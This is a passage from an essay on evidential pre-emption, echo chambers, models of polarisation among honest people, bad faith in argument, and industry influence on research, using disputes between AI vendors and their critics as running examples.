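Begby (2021) named this kind of warning in *Evidential Preemption*. In evidential pre-emption, a speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will later meet contrary evidence, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. The typical form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p".

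*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015 the television host Bill O'Reilly said wages had fallen under President Obama. He told viewers that Obama would blame an inherited recession, then himself blamed automation and the cost of doing business. Viewers who later heard Obama mention the recession had already heard O'Reilly set that explanation aside.

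Begby doesn't think all such warnings are manipulative. An engineer who tells a colleague that tomorrow's error count will look alarming because of planned maintenance is doing the colleague a favour. The controversial claim is that a warning can make it rational to discount the later evidence, even if the speaker never explains what is wrong with it. As Butzer sets it out, the main argument runs as follows:

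- If I am justified in believing a speaker's claim, I am also justified in trusting her assessment of the evidence for and against it.
- Her warning about q is part of that assessment. She knows about q and still believes p.
- So I may accept the warning along with the claim, and I needn't revise my belief when somebody tells me q.

A second argument uses probability. Unexpected evidence tends to move our beliefs more, and after the warning, q is no longer unexpected.

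Butzer accepts that pre-emption often persuades people, but denies that the warning itself gives them a good reason to discount anything. Against the premise about trust, he argues that a warning can reduce the trust it relies on. Suppose you ask a stranger the time, and she says it is two o'clock but warns you that others may say four. You would have believed her without the warning, but now you should wonder why anyone would disagree. Begby, who had anticipated cases like this, thinks pre-emption works best on contested subjects, where listeners can easily imagine why the other side would be mistaken or want to mislead them.

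Butzer therefore turns to a contested subject, the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. If a passer-by tells you that the decision was wrong but that others will defend it, you have no reason to ignore the next person you ask. If a professor of constitutional law tells you the same thing, you may reasonably discount what people in a bar say later. But you could have done so without the warning, because the professor knows more than they do. And if a second, equally eminent professor disagrees, the first professor's warning gives you no reason to ignore her. In each case, how much you should discount the later testimony depends on how much better informed the first speaker is. O'Reilly's regular viewers ignored his opponents because they already trusted him more.

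In response to the argument from probability, he agrees that expected testimony should change the listener's view little when it arrives, but says this is because the listener should already have allowed for it when they heard the warning.

Suppose a user thinks it is 50% likely that a coding assistant has got worse. A critic she trusts says it has, and she gives his claim a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her estimate to 80%. She also thinks the company is twice as likely to deny a fault that doesn't exist as one that does, so a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and would lower her estimate to 67%. If the critic adds that the company will deny the fault, and she is sure he is right about this, she should drop to 67% immediately. The denial itself then changes nothing, as Begby says, but she ends up at 67% with or without the warning.

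She could stay at 80% only if the company would issue the same denial whether or not the fault was real, which would make the denial contaminated evidence. The critic may be able to show this, perhaps by listing past denials that turned out to be false. That list would justify discounting the new denial even if nobody had predicted that the company would issue it.

Begby later defended a narrower case, which Butzer quotes. In it, I have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones, and Smith warns me that Jones will wrongly deny p. Without the warning, I might have taken Jones for a credible witness. Butzer replies that I have still learned that an apparently credible person disagrees, and should become slightly less confident in p straight away. This seems right if Smith says only that Jones will disagree. If Smith also tells me that Jones has often been wrong, I may discount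 what Jones says. Begby calls this source discrediting and distinguishes it from neutralisation, which is all that Butzer's paper deals with. Warnings about AI companies often do both, since "the company will deny it" usually implies that the company's denials are worthless.

Kelly raised a different objection to pre-emption. Suppose Smith and Jones are equally expert, each would warn me about the other, and a coin toss decides whom I meet first. If pre-emption worked, what I ought to believe would depend on the coin toss. Begby agreed that pre-emption fails in this case, but he suspects the order of evidence sometimes matters when some of it is higher-order. Butzer thinks the order is a distraction, because people can dismiss testimony in the same way after hearing it, by saying "he would say that, wouldn't he?"

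Some people go further and treat a denial as a sign of guilt. To be consistent, they would have to become less suspicious if the company didn't deny the fault. If their suspicion would rise either way, it should already be higher. A person who dismisses every reassuring safety report as a cover-up and every alarming one as marketing is treating the vendor's reports as unrelated to the truth. He may be right, but then he can't cite either kind of report as evidence for his own view. A vendor's engineers make the same mistake if they say that critics complain about every release, good or bad, and then cite a week without complaints as proof of quality.

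### Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles

People who ignore good evidence may never have seen it, or they may distrust its source. In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, Nguyen argues that public discussion of social media has confused these two problems. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for distrusting outsiders.

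A developer who gets all his news about a coding assistant from a forum of satisfied users may be in a bubble. Nobody has told him that the people who complain are dishonest, so reading a careful complaint might change his mind. In an echo chamber, the regulars have read the complaints but dismiss them because they think the people who complain are dishonest. Critics of a vendor can form an echo chamber too, if they read all its technical reports and dismiss each one as public relations.

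The remedy for a bubble is exposure to what its members have missed. Nguyen thinks exposure won't work on an echo chamber and may even strengthen it, because its members often hold beliefs that lead them to treat disagreement as confirmation. In the Pizzagate affair, members of an online forum believed that a Washington pizza restaurant was hiding a child-trafficking ring. When one of them entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police, other members decided he was a paid actor.

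This distinction affects how we should read research on media habits. Several studies have found that people regularly see news from the other political side, and some of the researchers concluded that worries about echo chambers are exaggerated. Nguyen points out that these findings are evidence only against bubbles, since members of an echo chamber may read the other side's news every day.

Nguyen's remedy is to restore trust between members and outsiders. His example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a neo-Nazi leader. When Black went to college, most students shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, then spent years rebuilding his view of the world. This is a single case, and Nguyen admits he doesn't know how to produce such trust reliably.

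The claim that exposure to outside views makes things worse has weaker support. Nguyen, following Begby, holds that when outsiders disagree as a leader predicted, followers gain some reason to trust the leader more. But outsiders would reject a false doctrine too, so their disagreement is a poor test of the leader. People may still react as Nguyen describes, but in Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiments, people on both sides shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read. That evidence came from unfamiliar researchers, not from a source the participants had learned to distrust, so the experiments don't rule out a backlash in a real echo chamber.

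### A model in which honest people split

Some communities divide even though both sides want the same thing and can read the same research. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) gives the example of Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some patients have symptoms after treatment. Most physicians attribute these to past damage or other illnesses, but a minority think the infection persists and needs months of antibiotics. The majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry influences the majority. O'Connor and Weatherall asked whether such distrust could keep a community divided even if everyone in it were honest and competent.

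They used a computer model in which each member of a group repeatedly chooses between two options. To put it in terms of an AI product, suppose a group of engineers have an old coding assistant that is known to solve half of their tasks. A new one solves either 60% or 40%, and they don't know which. In fact it solves 60%. Each round of the model goes like this:

1. Each engineer has a belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the new assistant is better. The starting beliefs are random.
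2. Engineers above 0.5 use the new assistant for a fixed number of tasks, and the others use the old one.
3. They all share their results with the whole group. Results from the old assistant teach nobody anything, because its success rate is already known.
4. Everyone updates their belief, giving less weight to results from engineers whose beliefs are further from their own.

If engineers trusted each other's results completely, the group would always reach a consensus, usually the right one. The splits come from the discount in the last step. Suppose Ian reports a result E to Jill. H is the claim that the new assistant is better. Jill isn't certain that Ian really got this result, so she averages over the two possibilities:

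new belief in H = P(H if E) × T + P(H if not E) × (1 − T)

T is her trust, meaning the probability she now gives to the result being real. It depends on the distance d between her belief and Ian's:

T = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how likely Jill thought that result was before Ian reported it, and m sets how fast trust falls with distance. If Jill and Ian have the same belief, d is 0 and T is 1, so she trusts him fully. Once d × m reaches 1, T equals P(E), so his report doesn't change her belief.

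In this example, m is 2. Ian is 60% confident that the new assistant is better than the old one. He tries it on ten tasks and it solves seven. That result is about five times as likely if the new assistant is better, so his confidence rises to 88%. Jill starts at 30%, and if she fully trusted Ian's result, she would rise to 68%. But her starting belief differs from Ian's by 0.3, so d is 0.3 and d × m is 0.6. She had thought this exact result 9.4% likely, so T is 1 − 0.6 × 0.906, or about 0.46. If she were sure the result wasn't real, her confidence would be 26%. Her new confidence is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 + 0.26 × 0.54, or about 45%.

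The table shows what would happen if the same result came from testers with other beliefs.

| Tester's belief | Distance from Jill | Jill's trust in the result | Jill's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 46% | 45% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 28% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 9% | 30% (no change) |

Jill's new belief is a weighted average of her old belief and the one full trust would have given her, with a weight of d × m on the old belief. With Ian at 60%, she gives his evidence 40% of its full effect. After this round he is at 88% and she is at 45%, so the distance between them has grown to 0.43 and she will give his next result only 14% of its full effect.

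Jill may still be persuaded, because a second result as good as the first would take her just past 50%, and she would then start testing the new assistant herself. A more sceptical engineer wouldn't get that far. If she starts at 20%, Ian's first result moves her to 27% and him to 88%. They are now more than 50 percentage points apart, so she ignores him from then on, unless a run of bad results brings him back within range. The good result moved both of them in the right direction, but it ended her trust in him because he moved further than she did.

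O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings. They tried groups of 2 to 20, 1 to 100 tests per round, success rates for the better option from 50.1% to 80%, and values of m from 0 to 3. Overall, half the runs ended in a stable split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the false belief. They warn readers not to take these percentages too seriously, since other settings would have given different ones. They counted a run as split even if only one member permanently disagreed with the rest.

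When m is 1 or less, everyone eventually agrees, although at m = 1 this takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Permanent splits become possible when m is above 1. At m = 1.1, for instance, somebody who is 4% confident in a belief ignores somebody who is 99% confident in it. Larger groups split slightly more often because they are more likely to include a strong sceptic. Clearer evidence makes splits less likely, but if distrust is strong enough, nearly every run ends in a split even when one option is obviously better. More distrust also leaves a larger share of the group with the false belief.

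In another version, people whose beliefs are far enough apart treat each other's reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion. A report of seven successes from a tester whose belief is 90% would lower Jill's belief from 30% to 26%. This change made splits slightly more common and drove the sceptics' beliefs close to zero.

### When distrust spreads to other questions

People who disagree about one thing often disagree about others with no obvious connection to it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended their model to show that this pattern can arise without a common cause, such as the ideology or personality trait usually offered as the explanation.

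Each member of the group now has beliefs about two unrelated questions, and trust depends on the distance between two people across both:

d = √(difference on question 1² + difference on question 2²)

Suppose two engineers are 60% and 50% confident that a coding assistant has got worse, and 90% and 10% confident that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. They are 0.1 apart on the first question, but 0.81 apart across both questions. At m = 1, each would give the other's test results 90% of their full effect if only the first question counted. Counting both reduces this to 19%, although the tests have nothing to do with catastrophes.

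In one set of runs, half of the group started out certain of the truth on the first question and the other half started out certain of the opposite. Their initial beliefs about the second question were random. When the group split on the second question, the new camps tended to match the old ones, more closely than in runs where trust on each question depended on that question alone. Which camp ended up with which belief was random. The same thing happened when people started with random beliefs on both questions, or on three. The original division could also be something other than a belief, such as political party or whether someone works for an AI company.

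Adding a second question also lowers the value of m above which permanent splits can happen, from 1 to about 0.71, because people's beliefs can then be further apart. When distrust was very strong, the group broke into as many as four camps, one for each combination of beliefs, so someone's answer to one question was a poorer guide to their answer to the other.

Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that much of this depends on their rule for measuring distance. If people instead decided whom to trust based on the question they agreed on most, adding more questions could only increase trust. Two engineers who were far apart on AI risk might still listen to each other because they agreed about the coding assistant.

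### How far the models apply

In the models, distrust among honest people is enough to produce lasting camps. This doesn't establish that distrust produced any particular real dispute, and three of the models' assumptions need checking before anyone applies the models to a real case.

One assumption is that people who disagree strongly enough ignore each other's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall varied how trust falls as disagreement grows, and got similar results as long as trust reached zero at some level of disagreement. If people always gave each other's evidence at least a little weight, no split was permanent, but agreement could take so long that the difference hardly mattered in practice.

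There is some evidence that people discount what they hear from those they disagree with. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on an unrelated task if they thought that person had different political views. This supports the idea that distrust spreads from one subject to another. It doesn't show that people ever stop trusting each other completely, and even a value of m too low for a permanent split would produce some discounting. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk also fits the models loosely, since participants in both groups said they would shift their views a lot if their own peers changed their minds.

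The models also assume that sceptics never test the option they doubt. Sceptics get all their information from believers, so once they stop trusting believers they learn nothing more. This is often true of AI products. A developer who cancels a subscription because the AI model got worse won't notice if the company fixes it. But people in these theoretical models trust their own results completely, so sceptics who had to try the new option now and then would eventually learn that it was better. This suggests that a vendor or critic who can't persuade the other side with test results may do better to let the other side run the test.

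Finally, everyone in the models reports results honestly, so distrust can only do harm. Real groups may include a propagandist who shares only the results that suit him, and others benefit from being able to ignore him. O'Connor and Weatherall therefore don't recommend trusting everyone equally. They suggest judging a source by whether its data keep differing from most other people's, instead of by whether one agrees with its conclusions.

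They also suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence. At m = 2, the sceptic at 27% ignores Ian at 88%, but she would give a tester at 55% about 44% of full weight. Both camps may therefore listen to an auditor they consider only slightly biased, even if they no longer listen to each other.

### Can a split be rational?

Nobody in the models believes something because they want to, but O'Connor and Weatherall don't claim that their rule for trust is rational. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, goes further and argues that people can become polarised without making any mistake in their reasoning.

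The argument starts from the literature on peer disagreement. If I should become less confident when an equally good judge disagrees with me, I should become more confident when one agrees. So a group of like-minded people who compare opinions may all reasonably become more certain.

Disagreement between groups is harder to explain, because it ought to make both sides less confident. Begby's answer is that I have to rely on what I already believe to decide who is a good judge. If I have good reason to think a claim is true, I also have some reason to think that people who accept it are better informed than people who reject it. Somebody who disagrees with me on one question after another begins to look reliably wrong. Begby calls such people "anti-peers", and their disagreement gives me a reason to become more confident.

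If I accept that someone is wrong more often than right, it is sound to become more confident when he disagrees with me. Suppose I am 70% sure that a coding assistant has got worse, and someone I think is right only 40% of the time says that it hasn't. He is 60% likely to say this if it has got worse and 40% likely if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of its having got worse, so I should move up to 78%. If I thought he was right half of the time, I should ignore him, and at 60% I should drop to 61%.

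Begby discusses two less flattering explanations. Cass Sunstein says that members of like-minded groups hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to hold views the group approves of. Robert Talisse says that agreement makes people feel good about their beliefs without giving them more evidence. Begby accepts that these things happen, but replies that politically engaged people usually know the other side's arguments quite well, and that agreement among well-informed people is higher-order evidence. Outsiders may have no way to tell which process is occurring in a given group.

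Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, also defends the rationality of people in echo chambers, but doubts that their confidence can keep rising. If I dismiss my opponents' testimony because I could predict it, I should dismiss my allies' testimony for the same reason. An unexpected opinion should count for more, as when a company's loudest defender admits that its product has got worse. Levy adds that critics of echo chambers need to show that people do discount dissent and overvalue agreement in this way.

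Nguyen describes a similar problem with choosing one's own advisers. Someone who picks his circle because its members believe in the Paleo diet shouldn't be reassured when they all recommend it. This objection applies only partly to Begby's account, because people may choose peers for their views on some questions and then learn from their agreement on others. The objection applies fully when the peers were chosen for their views on the question they agree about.

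Begby's account also conflicts with Independence, the premise that a person may not use the disputed reasoning to judge an opponent's reliability. Someone who counts each disagreement as another mistake by the other side resembles the man in Elga's thought experiment, who concluded that he was the better judge of horse races without ever seeing the results. Begby acknowledges the resemblance but replies that the person began with a justified belief, and that refusing to use it would mean pretending not to know something. His reply works best when the original evidence was strong. If that evidence was weak, this way of counting disagreements lets a small initial difference grow into a firm conviction that the other side is always wrong.

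Even if the initial belief was justified, a long list of disagreements is weaker evidence than it looks. Several may follow from one underlying difference, as Ann and Beth's did, and so count as only one possible mistake. The camps in Weatherall and O'Connor's results disagreed systematically on unrelated questions, although every member was honest and equally competent, and chance had decided which camp was right about what. A critic and a vendor's engineer who disagree about everything to do with AI could be in the same position. They would learn more about each other from questions that both can now check, such as whether the faults the critic reported last year turned up in the vendor's logs.

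## What bad faith is, and how evidence can mislead without it

After a long disagreement, a critic and a vendor's engineers each tend to conclude that the other side doesn't believe what it is saying. In 2026, for example, users of Claude Code accused Anthropic of hiding a downgrade. People call this bad faith, but they use the term for at least two things.

### Two definitions

In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis (2023) defines bad faith as a gap between someone's apparent reasons for doing something and their real ones. This is different from meaning harm. A soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire is acting in bad faith, but one who attacks in uniform isn't, because his enemies can see what he is trying to do. The gap needn't be deliberate, and Davis thinks bad faith is common because people often hide their motives even from themselves.

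Under the narrower definition, people argue in bad faith only if they deliberately misrepresent their beliefs or aims. This fits the standard examples, such as a company negotiator who enters talks with a union after deciding not to compromise. It also preserves the ordinary idea of a good-faith mistake, whereas almost no mistake would qualify if every unconscious bias counted as bad faith.

Davis replies that the difference hardly matters to a listener. If you tell me that a green apple is red, I end up with a false belief whether you are lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. Your report doesn't depend on the colour of the apple, so it is contaminated evidence either way. Davis is right about how much to believe the report, but intent still matters for blame and for what to do next. As Davis accepts, a biased person will often give way to a good counter-argument, while a liar will tell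 more lies to cover the first. The broad definition is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust a statement, and the narrow one for accusing somebody.

Davis argues that honest disagreements usually end quickly. If I think a concert is on Thursday and you have just read on the website that it is on Friday, I believe you at once. Davis infers that something else must be going on in arguments that drag on, and concludes that hidden motives are common. But in O'Connor and Weatherall's models, honest people can stay divided permanently because they discount each other's results, so a long disagreement is only weak evidence of a hidden motive.

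### Lying, bullshit and open advocacy

People can argue in bad faith without lying, that is, without saying anything they believe to be false. In *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) describe Sara, who has a good argument for a claim and a stronger argument against it. She rejects the claim, but she gives Michael only the argument in its favour, and he believes her. Sara believes every premise she offers, but she is arguing insincerely because she presents herself as believing a conclusion that she rejects. A vendor's engineer would be doing the same if he listed three tests on which a new model had improved but kept to himself a larger test that had convinced him the model was worse.

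An argument can be insincere even when the person making it has no opinion on what they claim. In another of their examples, a student wants to revise a particular theorem, so he tells a friend that a certain professor will presumably set the exam, although he has no idea who will. A mathematician who shows a colleague a proof and says she isn't sure it works is being sincere, because she has said what she thinks.

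The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean what people say when they don't care whether it is true. As Mukerji and Mannino (2022) explain in *Deeper into Argumentative Bullshit*, a liar has to keep track of the truth to misrepresent it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever is useful. Both act in bad faith because they pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The philosopher Thomas Carson extends the term "bullshit" to evasive answers, even ones that may be true. For example, a politician asked for her position on an issue might reply that she has always thought it important and welcomes the debate. A vendor evades the question in the same way if it answers "Did you change the model last week?" with "We are always working to improve quality."

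Motivated reasoners believe what they say, so they act in bad faith only by Davis's definition. Open advocates tell everyone that they are arguing for one side.

A company's lawyer may privately think her client is in the wrong. Dalla Rosa and Mancini's conditions, read strictly, would make her closing speech insincere. But nobody in court takes it for a report of her own beliefs, so she is more like the soldier in uniform. She would be in bad faith if she defended the product in a newspaper column as a concerned parent and didn't mention her client. If she had read certain logs and told the judge they didn't exist, she would simply be lying.

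A spokesman who sincerely repeats a false briefing is acting in good faith under both definitions. If the managers who wrote it knew it was false, they acted in bad faith. Calling the spokesman a liar is then unfair and easy to refute, and it would be more useful to ask who wrote the briefing and which logs they had read. He is less innocent if he had doubts and avoided asking, because he is vouching for something he has no opinion about.

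Suppose a critic knows of 40 injured users but says there are 400 because she believes the product should be off the market. She is sincere about her conclusion but lying about her evidence, which is bad faith on either definition, even if her cause is just. If she instead believes the figure of 400 because she wants the product withdrawn, she is in bad faith only on the broad definition. The same applies to an employee who overstates a medical chatbot's accuracy because he is sure it saves lives.

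Sometimes both sides hide what they really disagree about. Davis imagines a factory owner who wants to build on some wetlands and a campaigner who wants to stop him. The commission that will decide has a duty to protect birds but not wetlands, so the two argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. Neither cares much about the answer, and everybody else ends up knowing less about the gas. Similarly, if a vendor raised its prices but gave refunds only for faults, customers angry about the price would have a reason to report that the model had got worse.

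### Whether bad faith is a reason to ignore an argument

Bad faith matters a great deal when listeners have to take the speaker's word. People often ignore what someone says because they think that person is arguing in bad faith, but, as with a financial interest, this is a mistake if listeners can check the argument for themselves.

Selected facts can mislead even when each one is true. Michael could have checked every premise Sara gave him and still reached the wrong conclusion, because he needed to know what she had left out. Signs of bad faith are a good reason to look for missing facts before reaching a conclusion, but they don't make the stated facts false.

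Replying also takes time. At a public hearing on masks in Florida, one speaker gave the same reason for refusing to wear a mask as for refusing to wear underwear: "things gotta breathe". The philosopher José Ángel Gascón, whose work Mukerji and Mannino discuss, thinks a careful rebuttal would miss the point, because the speaker wasn't seriously offering a reason. Engineers can likewise stop answering someone who makes a new accusation every time the engineers answer the last one. But deciding not to spend time on the accusations doesn't entitle them to say that the accusations are false.

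### The policy of assuming good faith

Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith* asks editors to assume that other people aren't deliberately trying to harm the encyclopedia, even when their edits do harm it. This is mainly because most people are trying to help, and because accusations of bad faith tend to provoke counter-accusations. The guideline makes an exception for obvious evidence to the contrary, such as vandalism, and advises editors to criticise conduct without mentioning motives. It also warns against citing the rule too aggressively, since telling someone to assume good faith can itself imply that they haven't.

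Damon Linker makes a similar case about public debate in *The deceptive allure of crying 'bad faith'*, published in The Week. He argues that strident or exaggerated writing doesn't prove insincerity, and that we will never know other people's motives for sure. The second claim is too strong, because internal documents sometimes prove what people's motives were, as they did for the tobacco companies.

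Davis objects that assuming good faith makes sense only where hidden motives are rare, and proposes treating motives as off-topic and discussing the evidence instead. If someone keeps dodging the question, one can suggest a specific motive, such as "you're changing the subject because you don't want to be pinned down". This gives the other person something definite to answer, unlike a general charge of bad faith.

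Readers who reviewed Davis's essay defended the policy on other grounds. One wrote that its purpose is to stop quarrels from escalating, which doesn't require believing anything false about people. Another saw it as a check on one's own hidden motives, since someone in a conflict has a motive to think badly of the other side.

Davis and Wikipedia give much the same practical advice, which is to talk about what people did. But Wikipedia can safely be generous because its editors can see and undo every change. Outsiders who wrongly trust a vendor may never see the logs that would have shown their mistake. Wikipedia's copyright rule suits these outsiders better. Editors assume that a person who uploads a picture means to obey the law, but they still require the paperwork. Similarly, users can treat a vendor's engineers as honest and still ask for the logs.

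### How true results can mislead

The tobacco industry is the standard example of organised bad faith. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) retell the story in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1952 Reader's Digest published "Cancer by the Carton", and within a year researchers had reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. The big tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and in 1954 set up a research committee, supposedly to study smoking and health. The committee sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The industry also paid for new studies and published the results only if they suited it. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease. Documents from lawsuits in the 1990s revealed their strategy of making the science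 look unsettled to delay regulation.

That was bad faith on either definition, but Weatherall and colleagues wanted to know how much a propagandist could achieve using only honest research. In their model, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's, researchers choose between an old option and a better new one, but here the researchers trust one another completely. The model adds policy makers, who run no tests, start out sceptical of the new option and listen to some of the researchers. It also adds a propagandist, who sees all the results and shows the policy makers only those in which the new option did badly.

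In the earlier example, the old coding assistant solves 50% of tasks and the new one 60%, although the engineers think the new one may solve only 40%. If twenty engineers each try the new assistant on ten tasks, about three of them will, by chance, see it solve fewer than five.

A manager who is 25% confident that the new assistant is better hears from two engineers that it solved six out of ten tasks for each of them. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so her confidence rises to 63%. A salesman for the old assistant then forwards her three genuine results from other engineers, who saw the new one solve four, four and three tasks out of ten. The two results of four cancel the two results of six. The result of three has a likelihood ratio of 0.20, so her confidence falls to 6%. If she had seen all twenty results, in which the new assistant solved 120 of the 200 tasks, the combined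 likelihood ratio would have been about 11 million and she would have been practically certain that it was better.

The manager went wrong by treating the salesman's results as a fair sample. Suppose she had known that there were twenty engineers and that he had forwarded every poor result he could find. If the new assistant solved only 40% of tasks, she would have expected him to find about 13 poor results. Finding exactly three is roughly 20,000 times more likely if it solves 60% than if it solves 40%. His three results would then have been strong evidence in the assistant's favor, even though he was trying to discredit it.

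In many of Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the researchers settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. On average, each round changes a policy maker's belief like this:

new belief = old belief × S × P

S, the effect of the researchers, is above 1, and P, the effect of the propagandist, is below 1. The propagandist gains from a long debate if S × P is less than 1, but can only slow the policy makers down if it is more than 1.

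Someone who chooses which results to show policy makers does best when the difference between the options is small and each study is small, because freak results are then more common. Adding researchers can even help him if policy makers don't listen to more of them, because he then has more freak results to choose from.

A propagandist who runs his own tests gains most by making them as small as possible. Suppose he wants to discredit an option that works 55% of the time, and he can run 1,000 trials. If he runs 1,000 studies of one trial each, every one equivalent to a screenshot of a single chatbot answer, he can publish about 450 failures and nothing else. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly show that the option works more often than it fails.

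Journalists can do some of the same damage without meaning to. In another version of the model, policy makers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still move towards the truth, but often more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and never faster.

The policy makers in the model never account for the propagandist choosing which results to share, so they are easier to fool than a reader who knows who is sending the results. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers listen to more researchers and allow for the possibility that someone may have filtered the evidence. They also acknowledge that a model can't prove that the tobacco campaign succeeded in this way.

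### Funding honest researchers

Someone who wants favourable results can also pay the researchers most likely to produce them. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that this can bias a whole field without changing anybody's opinion.

Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method, and those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased the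 risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth held the same views before he took the companies' money. Anyone who had investigated his honesty would have found nothing wrong, and the field would still have been biased.

They tested the idea in a model with 20 researchers. Patients do well 50% of the time without a drug and 45% of the time with it. Each researcher uses a slightly different method, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. Industry pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods flatter the drug by more than a set amount. When a researcher leaves, a newcomer copies the method of one of the others, with this probability:

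chance of copying a researcher = that researcher's trials ÷ everyone's trials

Suppose 19 researchers remain, each running 75 trials, and two of them use methods that favour the drug. The newcomer has an 11% chance of copying one of those two. If industry pays each of the two to run 100 more trials, the chance rises to 22%, and their results have more influence on everyone else's beliefs.

Even modest industry funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. It had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because industry then could not favor one method over another.

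Independent funding didn't always help. A public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers made things worse, because industry money had made some of them productive. The agency did better when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging applicants. This may be hard in practice, since it means disregarding sound work because of who paid for it.

### The comparison between tobacco and technology companies

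Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies' funding of universities works much as the tobacco industry's did. They looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

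That is a lot of company money, but it isn't evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers, because the figure for all professors working on AI was also 58%. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can distort research whatever the funder intends. They don't claim that the companies are trying to influence research, and they point out that we know the tobacco companies' intentions only because of lawsuits.

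They also accept that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harms of AI are harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer. They chose tobacco partly because of the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. That reaction may make readers more alert, but it isn't evidence about technology companies.

Academics who read early versions objected that peer review was enough protection. Holman and Bruner's argument is a good reply, because reviewers check the papers they receive and can't see the studies that nobody funded. Industry scientists object that they have the same training and standards as everyone else. That may be true, but selection can skew the evidence even when every scientist is honest.

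Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give more recent examples in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. In one, Meta and outside academics ran experiments around the 2020 US election. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The raw result was statistically significant, but not after a correction for the number of things the researchers had tested. Meta had used looser standards in earlier work on the benefits of its products. The correction is good practice, so the fair complaint is about applying it to harms and not to benefits.

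During the same project, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on factory chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution. According to an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Meta replied that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. Even if it did, results from those months are a poor guide to the platform's normal effects.

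*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of industry ties. It covers 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the papers mentioned such a tie anywhere. The difference of 29 percentage points is the "nearly one-third" in the title of the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

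A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of company support. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to fund research that puts the responsibility on users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say whether companies changed what researchers studied or picked people who already studied those topics. They also didn't test whether industry ties affected the papers' findings.

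Their boldest estimate is that about 80% of the papers had some industry tie among authors, editors or reviewers. They reached it by assuming that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 whose names were public. Ties are also a loose measure of influence, since having once co-written a paper with a Google employee counts as one even if the new paper is about the platform X.

The same standards apply to the people making these arguments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that two of them belong to a research centre that has received Microsoft funding, and that one worked on a project with a Meta grant. They haven't released their data, because it would identify individuals, so their count is harder to check. Cailin O'Connor co-authored both papers, the propaganda model and the models of polarisation, so these works are less independent of one another than they may look.

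There is less evidence about AI research itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) studied citations, and its title gives two of its main findings. High citation counts may reflect influence, but they may also reflect better data and more computing power. The paper also repeats an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's social effects in "top AI journals" had an author with financial ties to big technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla report the same percentage, but it describes 10 of 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*, which are not AI journals. If the figure comes from there, it was repeated inaccurately in a way that made it more impressive, without anybody lying.

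### Campaigners and foundations

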